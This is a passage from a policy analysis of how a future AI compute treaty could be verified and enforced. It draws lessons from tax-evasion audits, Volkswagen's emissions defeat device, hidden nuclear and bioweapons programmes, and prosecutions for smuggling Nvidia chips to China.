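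Independent records make concealment much harder. Guyton and colleagues cite IRS estimates that people fail to report 63% of income for which the IRS gets little or no information from anyone else, but only 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. Even a tax lawyer cannot hide a salary that her employer has reported. The closest equivalent for AI would be records kept by chip makers and electricity suppliers instead of by the developer.

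### The dispute over the tax estimates

It is much harder to say how much the audits missed. Guyton and colleagues give three estimates, which depend on assumptions about the amount of hidden wealth, its returns and the accuracy of business tax returns:

| | Random audits alone | Low estimate | Main estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1%'s income that goes unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
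| Share of all unreported income that belongs to the top 1% | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

These figures leave out evasion that a better auditor would have found. The most thorough auditors find about three times as much as the average auditor, so the IRS scales up its totals. In the first version of the paper, from 2021, Guyton and colleagues also scaled up their estimates and concluded that the top 1% failed to report more than 20% of their income. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter replied that the method overstated evasion among top earners.

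The argument was about who should get the extra evasion. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, gave an example in which 10% of auditors find everything and 90% find a fifth of what is there. Auditors as a whole then find

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%

of all evasion, and multiplying their findings by 3.6 gives the right total. But 3.6 is the wrong number for every individual taxpayer. It should be 1 for those who had a thorough auditor and 5 for everyone else. Whether these errors inflate or reduce the estimate for the top 1% depends on which taxpayers they push into that group. When Reck and colleagues tried Auten and Splinter's alternative on their own data, the estimate for the top fell, and they accepted that their original method might overstate evasion there. The 2025 version distributes the extra evasion differently and puts the unreported share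 for the top 1% at 17.1%, with a range of 14.1% to 21.8% for different assumptions about offshore accounts and private businesses. Other ways of distributing the extra evasion would widen that range.

Some researchers reach the opposite conclusion about who evades most. In *Who Evades Taxes?* (2025), Splinter, William Gorman and Jamie McGuire use random audits and certain IRS assumptions to estimate that the rate of noncompliance is four times higher in the poorest fifth of the population than in the top 1%. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”*, object that Auten and Splinter's related work on inequality depends on an assumption about what random audits detect, even though two-thirds of the estimated under-reporting never appears in the audit data.

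Random audits cannot show how much they miss, so the disclosures and the direct audits of firms are better evidence of that. According to Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter did not dispute in their comment that random audits miss a substantial amount at the top of the income distribution. The evidence that standard inspections failed against well-advised taxpayers is therefore much stronger than any estimate of the total.

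### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen's engineers had an advantage over US regulators because they designed the cars and knew exactly what the emissions test would measure. Regulators approved new cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

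The people who exposed Volkswagen's fraud weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to hold them up as an example to Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three cars on ordinary roads in 2013 with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or to argue that no diesel could comply. The study cost no more than about $70,000, according to press reports.

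Measuring the excess emissions took much less time than proving their cause. European Commission scientists had already reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted two to four times the legal limit on the road, but the gap could have meant only that the laboratory test was unrealistic. For more than a year after the West Virginia results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen gave regulators technical explanations, and it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. In August 2015, an employee told Californian officials about the software, against instructions from management. Volkswagen formally admitted it on 3 September, about seven years after the first affected cars went on sale.

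The software defeated the test it was designed for but failed against a measurement its designers had not planned for, which supports using inspections that AI developers can't predict. Regulators also needed the power to keep the cars off the market, and a private group to pay for the measurement that started the inquiry. The secret lasted longer than Sanchirico's view of conspiracies as fragile would suggest. The company's plea agreement says that supervisors chose to use the software in 2006. An employee told regulators about it nine years later, after they had applied heavy pressure.

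Cheating on emissions tests has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. In 2016, the company agreed to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion. US courts sentenced one engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years, and in 2025 a German court convicted four more former employees and sent two of them to prison.

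The threat of such penalties did not deter Volkswagen. The company expected to pass the test, and it may also have expected a much smaller fine if it was caught. When shareholders sued in 2016, Volkswagen argued that earlier US cases had ended in moderate fines. Hyundai and Kia, for example, had paid a civil penalty of $100 million in 2014 for overstating fuel economy. No one had ever paid a penalty as large as Volkswagen's for such an offence. Regulators later reached settlements over diesel software with Fiat Chrysler and Daimler too, which suggests that Volkswagen was not the only manufacturer to pass the laboratory test this way. The number of undiscovered cases is unknown.

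### AI tools and the spread of skill

AI tools may be giving ordinary offenders some of the knowledge that used to distinguish experts. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (2026) that computers have separated ability from skill. In the 1990s, breaking into a computer system took expertise. Later, people with little understanding could use attack programs written by others, and now AI models can carry out attacks with little instruction. He adds that skilled attackers still get better results from the same models.

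Schneier worries that the new attackers will be less restrained as well as more numerous. Doctors know how to poison people but rarely do so, which he attributes to the moral code they absorb during their long training. Somebody who gets the same knowledge from an AI model skips that training. Professional training did not stop Volkswagen's engineers from taking part in an organised fraud, but murder is a much greater step than cheating on an emissions test, so he may be right about the worst crimes. He also expects the safeguards that companies build into their models to delay attackers by only a few months, because people can run other models without safeguards on their own computers. This depends on his claim, for which he offers no measurements, that small open models are as good as the leading ones, especially when used in groups.

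Evidence on how offenders use these tools is less dramatic. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, searched cybercrime forums for discussions of AI between January and July 2025. They reviewed 12,707 threads and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums, ranging from beginners' sites to closed communities that vet their members. Participants were increasingly curious about AI, and some tried to misuse legal tools or build criminal ones. Others doubted that the tools worked well, or worried about the effects on their business and security. Dupont and colleagues also criticise exaggerated claims about AI and crime, such as a report that 80% of ransomware already used AI, which security professionals quickly rejected.

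Forum posts are weak evidence of what people can do, because posters can easily exaggerate and the most capable offenders may keep quiet. The posts also predate the models that Schneier describes, so the doubts of early 2025 may be out of date. Neither source measures whether AI helps offenders avoid detection, which matters most for the argument about skill and deterrence. If it does, ordinary offenders would become more like the skilled one in the previous section's example, who could conceal a violation far more cheaply. Inspectors can use the same tools, and Schneier thinks any solution will have to include AI used for defence.

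Even a very good AI adviser supplies only knowledge. It can't give its user the fortune needed for an offshore structure, control over the design of a car that a regulator will test, or the money for the chips that a frontier training run needs. At the proposed treaty's much lower limits, however, more people could afford the hardware, and a lack of expertise may be what stops them. AI tools could therefore noticeably increase the number of actors that an authority has to watch.

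## Evidence from states that hid weapons programmes

Arms control is the closest thing to a test of enforcing rules against states with first-rate scientists. Unlike Volkswagen, a state can close its borders, order its scientists to keep quiet and turn inspectors away. For more than fifty years, governments have tried to find out whether others were secretly building nuclear weapons, with some successes and some serious failures.

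### The record of nuclear verification

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to make. Almost every country has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply. Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it to confirm that none is missing. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of enough to make one bomb, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, also lets inspectors look for undeclared facilities.

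Baker compared how well the main verification systems had worked:

| System | Known serious cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared nuclear facilities | Secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria; smaller projects in Yugoslavia and South Korea | Routine inspections missed them |
| The same inspections plus the Additional Protocol | Undeclared activities in Iran | Inspectors found them but could not establish the details |
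| US–Russian missile treaties with on-site inspections | One banned Russian missile | The United States accused Russia about five years after development began |
| Sensors for nuclear explosions | Six known North Korean tests | The network detected all six |

He concludes that the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure. He also finds that whenever inspectors missed a secret nuclear programme, somebody discovered it or the state abandoned it before it produced a weapon. No state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea came closest. The first inspections there showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but it later left the treaty and built weapons.

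Inspections of declared nuclear material seem to have deterred cheating at the inspected facilities. Baker found no case of a state trying to take a significant quantity from an inspected facility, although Iraq planned to in 1990. States that wanted a bomb generally built secret facilities instead, and inspectors were only partly responsible for stopping them. A war ended Iraq's programme, and Israel bombed a building in Syria several years before the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear sites in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war.

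The number of cases is also small. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the treaty. Suppose each had a one-in-three chance of secretly succeeding. The probability that all seven would fail is still

(2/3)^7 ≈ 0.06.

Seven failures are decent evidence against a success rate much above a third, but they are compatible with a rate of 10% or 20%. Even that would be far too high for an AI treaty that has to stop every actor. The Additional Protocol has been tested by only one known weapons programme, so its clean record is even weaker evidence.

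These counts omit any programme that nobody discovered. Baker doubts that there have been many. Governments that build bombs for deterrence or prestige want others to know about them, and a change of leadership can bring old secrets out. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. This argument is fairly good for finished weapons but less convincing for programmes that governments quietly gave up. It is also less convincing for AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model for research or espionage without announcing it.

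### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed one of those reactors in 1981, Iraq began secret work on enriching uranium. Davis and Kay (1992), who both served on the inspection teams that uncovered the programme, put its value over the following decade at $5–10 billion and its staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. Before those teams found it, the programme had gone "virtually undetected" by the IAEA's annual inspections, according to Kerr and Nikitin (2017) of the Congressional Research Service.

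Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (2010), Iraq's agreement essentially limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about anything else. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no treaty member had given it a reason to request one in Iraq.

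Outside experts had also misjudged what Iraq's engineers could do. Iraq relied mainly on an enrichment method that American scientists had used in the 1940s and that most specialists by then thought too inefficient for a weapons programme. Iraqi engineers made it more reliable with modern electronics. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider this method a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. An AI authority could make a similar mistake if it ignored hardware that its experts considered obsolete.

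After Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991, the ceasefire terms in theory let inspectors go anywhere. During their first visit in May, an Iraqi fled the country and said he had been an engineer on a huge enrichment project. Iraq frustrated several attempts to see the equipment, each made with at least six hours' notice, so on 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound in Al Fallujah. Guards refused to let them in, but inspectors on a water tower saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Some of the team drove around the compound, photographed the convoy, and kept the film even though Iraqi security men shot at them.

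On 7 July, Iraq's foreign minister sent the United Nations an account of what he called a "peaceful nuclear programme", according to the British government's Iraq Inquiry report. In September, inspectors in Baghdad found reports on the design of a bomb. Security forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before the two sides agreed to share copies of the documents.

Iraq had kept its enrichment work secret for about nine years, and Davis and Kay estimated that it was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. That may be too short, because only 8 of the 70 machines planned for the main plant were running when the bombing began. Iraq had been installing about one a month, so the other 62 would have taken five more years at that pace. Davis and Kay acknowledge that they don't know whether the full plant would have worked as designed. The Institute for Science and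 International Security reported that the head of the programme told inspectors Iraq did not plan a test until it had several weapons. Sensors for nuclear explosions would therefore not have raised the alarm in time.

Even with their new powers, inspectors in Iraq needed years to establish that nothing was left. One team searched for a reported underground reactor and found no sign of it, according to a United Nations report on the IAEA's tenth inspection. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, was quoted in Dawn as saying that by December 1998, after more than seven years of inspections, there was no indication that Iraq had produced a nuclear weapon or could still make significant amounts of material for one.

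### The Additional Protocol

The failure in Iraq resulted partly from how governments had designed the system. Baker reports a common explanation that the original negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities, but he found little direct evidence for it. After 1991, the IAEA and its members spent years revising that design, and the IAEA's board approved the model for the Additional Protocol in May 1997.

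A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including some research and factories that handle no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples almost anywhere else in the country, though a state that cannot provide access may offer alternatives. Acceptance is voluntary, and by 30 June 2025 the Protocol was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA.

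Even with better access, the IAEA has not been able to rule out hidden activity quickly. Baker notes that for 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a standard agreement and the Protocol. In 2026, the European Union told the IAEA's board that the agency had cleared 75 states and was still evaluating 63. The unresolved share was about 45% both times, partly because the agency does not treat a lack of evidence against a state as proof that it is hiding nothing.

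Iran's case shows how late inspectors can discover a hidden programme. Inspectors used the Protocol to take samples at three suspected sites and found particles of man-made uranium at all of them. The IAEA assessed in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. More than twenty years later, Iran had still not given a technically credible explanation.

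### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union faced no inspectors when it secretly developed biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in effect since 1975, bans developing and producing such weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union and then Russia violated it for nearly two decades, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Five military sites and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants took part. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. As many as 65,000 people worked in the wider programme.

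In 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until the 1990s. Western governments had reason to be suspicious, but as with Volkswagen's emissions, outsiders could not easily disprove the violator's innocent explanation.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, was its first defector, leaving for Britain in October 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and supplied further details. Site visits achieved less. British and American experts toured four sites in 1991, but the laboratories had been cleaned up and their hosts denied the programme, according to CounterVortex's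 *Biopreparat*, a secondary account.

The programme was thus exposed by people who worked in it, but only after a very long time. The earlier example of a 50-person project assumed that each participant had a 2% chance per year of revealing it. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of Biopreparat scientists who were experts on deadly pathogens at 1,000 to 2,000. If 1,000 of them could have exposed the programme, and the first did so 14 years after the treaty took effect, the rate was roughly

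1 ÷ (1,000 × 14) ≈ 0.007% per year.

This rate is about 280 times lower than the assumed 2%. An estimate based on one defection is very uncertain, but even a rate ten times higher would be far below 2%. Soviet scientists had few chances to leave the country, and some may not have known there was anything to expose. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work violated the treaty. AI researchers who can change employers and travel freely would probably be more likely to talk, but a government that wanted to hide an AI project could take those freedoms away from the people working on it.

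### A model of hiding and detection

Past cases may be a poor guide if technology changes how easily states can hide weapons programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help states hide a nuclear programme and technologies that help others find it. The first group includes 3D printing and AI models that can replace scarce experts. On the detection side, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year project that used machine learning to search trade records. At least ten of the companies and other entities it identified later appeared on a US export control list.

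The model gives hiding a score, P, and detection a score, D. Detection starts ahead, at 50 against 20. Hiding technology improves continuously towards a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. Detection improves in jumps, because governments tend to invest in it after a crisis. By default, D rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

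0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4(P − D))).

This is close to 100% when detection is well ahead, 55% when the scores are equal, and never less than 10%. Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret programmes at an average rate of 0.05 per year worldwide. In some scenarios, this rate rises up to fourfold once hiding is far ahead, because more states are tempted to try. Other scenarios include a large early investment that raises D by 32 points within six years and makes detectors more sensitive to small differences between the scores. The results are the probabilities of at least one undetected programme within ten years:

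| Doubling time of hiding technology | Usual detection | Early investment | Usual detection, more states tempted | Early investment, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The results depend mostly on when hiding overtakes detection. Nearly every programme gets caught before that date, but soon afterwards only about one in ten does. With a constant rate of attempts, the expected number of undetected programmes is roughly 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years hiding is ahead. In the slowest scenario, hiding overtakes detection after 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years and gives 0.17 programmes, or a 16% chance of at least one. In the fastest scenario, it does so after 1.1 years, and the early investment delays this by only about four months. Allison and Herzog therefore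 conclude that if hiding technology improves that quickly, governments would gain more by restricting the technology or reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons.

Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic and do not claim that it predicts the future. Nobody has measured the two scores, which have no natural unit. If hiding started at 30 instead of 20, the expected number of undetected programmes in the slowest scenario would rise from 0.17 to about 0.27. Allison and Herzog support the assumed rate of 0.05 partly by counting secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that are still secret. The model is useful for comparing policies under stated assumptions, but its percentages are not estimates of the real risk.

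### What carries over to AI

Baker notes that nuclear and AI verification both have to work against well-resourced states, protect industrial and military secrets, and deal with equipment that has lawful uses. Counting is useful in both, and he suggests that chips may be easier to count than uranium because their supply chain is concentrated. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying AI rules through chips would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation would include developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' data, and setting up a limited inspection system that governments could expand later.

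Nuclear weapons programmes and AI development differ greatly in the physical traces they leave. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect and analyse, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. A data centre doing prohibited work uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does one running lawful services. Inspectors may therefore need to check what the chips were computing, which has no precedent in nuclear arms control. Biopreparat may be a closer comparison here than nuclear programmes, because its laboratories also had plausible civilian purposes.

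Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. When inspectors destroyed Iraq's enrichment equipment, Iraq kept the knowledge but would have had to rebuild the plant before it could make a weapon. If a state has already trained a prohibited model, copies of the weights could survive elsewhere even after inspectors destroy the data centre.

Inspectors would also have less time to detect a hidden AI programme than a nuclear one. After nine years of work, Iraq still didn't have enough material for a bomb, so inspectors who arrived late could still stop it, whereas a training run can finish in a few months. Evaluations that take years are tolerable for nuclear programmes, which usually take longer, but would be much too slow for an AI treaty unless inspectors found the hidden data centre before training began.

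## Evidence from the enforcement of AI chip export controls

To find a hidden data centre before training begins, an inspector would have to know where the chips went. The United States has been trying to keep advanced chips out of China since August 2022, when it began to restrict sales of Nvidia's best products there. These export controls are the largest working test of enforcement over AI hardware. They don't limit what anyone trains, but the officials who enforce them have to track large numbers of chips through a world market, as a treaty authority would.

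### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, decides which chips need an export licence, and its rules have both tightened and loosened. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China, even if its data centre is in another country. BIS had to clarify this in May 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia's newest chips still cannot be sold there. *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that chipmakers have received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced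 chips in China, including H200s, but few seem to have arrived. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November.

Until late 2026, the controls left two large gaps. Exporters could ship chips to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore without a licence, and Chinese companies could generally rent chips in foreign data centres legally. A rule that took effect on 19 November narrows both gaps (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. They also need one to supply such chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies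 based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, 750 H100s would take about five months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but about 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the proposed treaty would ban training. Real training runs are slower, but the rule would still leave a Chinese company free to rent enough hardware to break the treaty's limit within weeks.

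### The prosecutions

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts roughly $974 million of chips and servers that prosecutors have named in four recent federal cases. Three of the cases account for almost all of that amount.

In Operation Gatekeeper, investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misstated the goods and the recipients. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, with sentencing due in February 2026. Prosecutors charged two other men with conspiracy.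 Both were in custody when the department announced the operation in December 2025, and the charges were still unproven.

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and outside broker Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to violate export law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. The department alleges that at least $510 million of servers went on to China during a few weeks in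 April and May 2025. It gives no figure for the rest of the period, although some press accounts treat all $2.5 billion as smuggled.

The alleged deception worked on people who inspected the equipment in person. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real servers had already left for China. With eight chips each, a common configuration, 2,107 servers would hold almost 17,000 chips, more than a thousand times what the proposed treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, but surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

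Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. He has agreed to give evidence if prosecutors ask, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. The case against Liaw and Chang remains unproven, because Liaw has pleaded not guilty and must appear in court in May 2027, and Chang is at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

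In the newest of the three cases, prosecutors in California announced charges on 1 October 2026 against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. They allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore, and that the buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The charges are conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Lui first appeared in court the same day.

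Little is public about how investigators found these schemes. The department's announcements of the first two cases don't identify what first led investigators to them, and Tom's Hardware's report on the third names only the agencies involved. In a smaller case, however, three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies, and Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. The purchases seem to have fallen through by February 2024. Sellers can therefore stop smuggling before anything ships if they check the buyer and choose to report what they find.

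In the larger cases, enforcement was slow compared with a training run. Hsu pleaded guilty about five months after the period his case covers. The Super Micro charges came ten months after the shipments of spring 2025, and the charges against Lui came at least 21 months after the alleged conduct. Investigators may have learned of the schemes earlier, but a developer who received Lui's alleged shipments could have completed seven three-month training runs before his arrest.

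### How much reached China

Several estimates suggest that smuggling went far beyond the charged cases. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated its scale in 2024, and their publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), summarised their estimate in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling up to the end of 2025. Engadget reported that unnamed officials gave Bloomberg a minimum figure. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, expressed in electrical power.

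| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 | Public evidence and a probabilistic model |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Indictments and press investigations, with an allowance for undetected smuggling |
| US officials | To October 2026 | More than 115,000 chips | Unnamed sources |
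| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years", to late 2026 | Hardware using over 1.5 gigawatts | A model of chip production and destinations |

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and a newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent. Tom's Hardware converts the 1.5 gigawatts into 1.5 million of Nvidia's B200s or 2.1 million H200s by assuming that the chips use all the power. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes power for cooling and the rest of the servers, the number of chips would be considerably lower.

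The evidence behind the estimates is also uneven. Grunewald and Fist based one of their inputs on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but sellers can list chips they don't have, and CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records may be better evidence because smugglers don't keep them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't identify any smugglers.

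Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much chip diversion is discovered. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. That is a little under half of the true total if the total was 660,000, and less than a fifth if it was 1.6 million. Much of this evidence came from journalists, too late to stop the chips.

The share that led to charges was much smaller. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, hardware equal to 660,000 H100s would cost about $20 billion. The $974 million in Dennis's four cases is about 5% of that, or about 10% if newer chips cost half as much for the same performance. The $50 million seized in Operation Gatekeeper is about 0.25%, or 0.5% at the lower price. Other seizures would raise these shares, but they would have to be very large to raise them much.

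Such low shares matter for deterrence. Hao Global faced a maximum fine of twice its gross gain, which by Becker's formula deters a company only if the chance of conviction is above one half. If that chance were 5% to 10%, the fine would have to be at least 10 to 20 times the gain. The share of hardware that ends up in an indictment is only a loose guide to one smuggler's risk, and Hsu personally faced prison as well as a fine. But prison deters only people a court can reach, and prosecutors say Chang is still in Taiwan. Taiwan has, however, started to bring its own cases. In August 2026, its prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China.

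Dennis writes that BIS works with a fraction of the money involved in this trade. The agency's limits also show in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips. When the US government became suspicious of the company, it asked Nvidia to audit it. According to press reports that Grunewald collected, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the Justice Department is investigating. Whatever the truth about Megaspeed, a treaty could not rely on a count that left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for and was then revised without published evidence.

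### Nvidia and the warning signs

For years, Nvidia maintained that its most advanced chips were not reaching China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said the company follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. He also said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*).

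Officials and critics think Nvidia should have been suspicious. OBON's servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which OBON did not have, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts for AI. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", as Engadget reported. It argued that startups can use servers to raise money for data-centre space, so they may reasonably order the servers before they have the space. It added that American companies obey the law as it stands, and that buyers in China have no need to smuggle because of progress at the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

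The point about financing is fair for a single order, since a new company may well buy first and build later. It is weaker for a series of orders over two years, because by then somebody could have checked whether the building existed. Nvidia earns money from each sale and faces no penalty if a customer deceives it, so it has little reason to check customers carefully. Nvidia has since said that it will require some foreign data centres to use a tracking tool.

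In October 2026, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", citing diversion of less than half of 1% in recent court cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Even a small percentage can also be a large number of chips. Nvidia says tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries, and half of 1% of 20 million is 100,000. A company could reasonably ignore a loss of that size, but under a treaty that allows 16 unmonitored chips in one place, 100,000 chips would be enough for more than 5,800 violations.

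### Whether the smugglers needed skill

The known cases relied on false paperwork, front companies and intermediaries. None required knowing how chips work or how to train a model. This has two possible explanations, and the record does not contain enough evidence to distinguish between them.

Smugglers may not have needed technical skill. Documents that named a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore were enough to get chips out of the United States without a licence. Expertise in concealment adds little if a forged document already brings the risk of detection close to its minimum. Buyers in China have not always hidden their purchases either. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, drew partly on Chinese government records to find that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Many Chinese companies did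 not have to smuggle chips because they could rent remote access to them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

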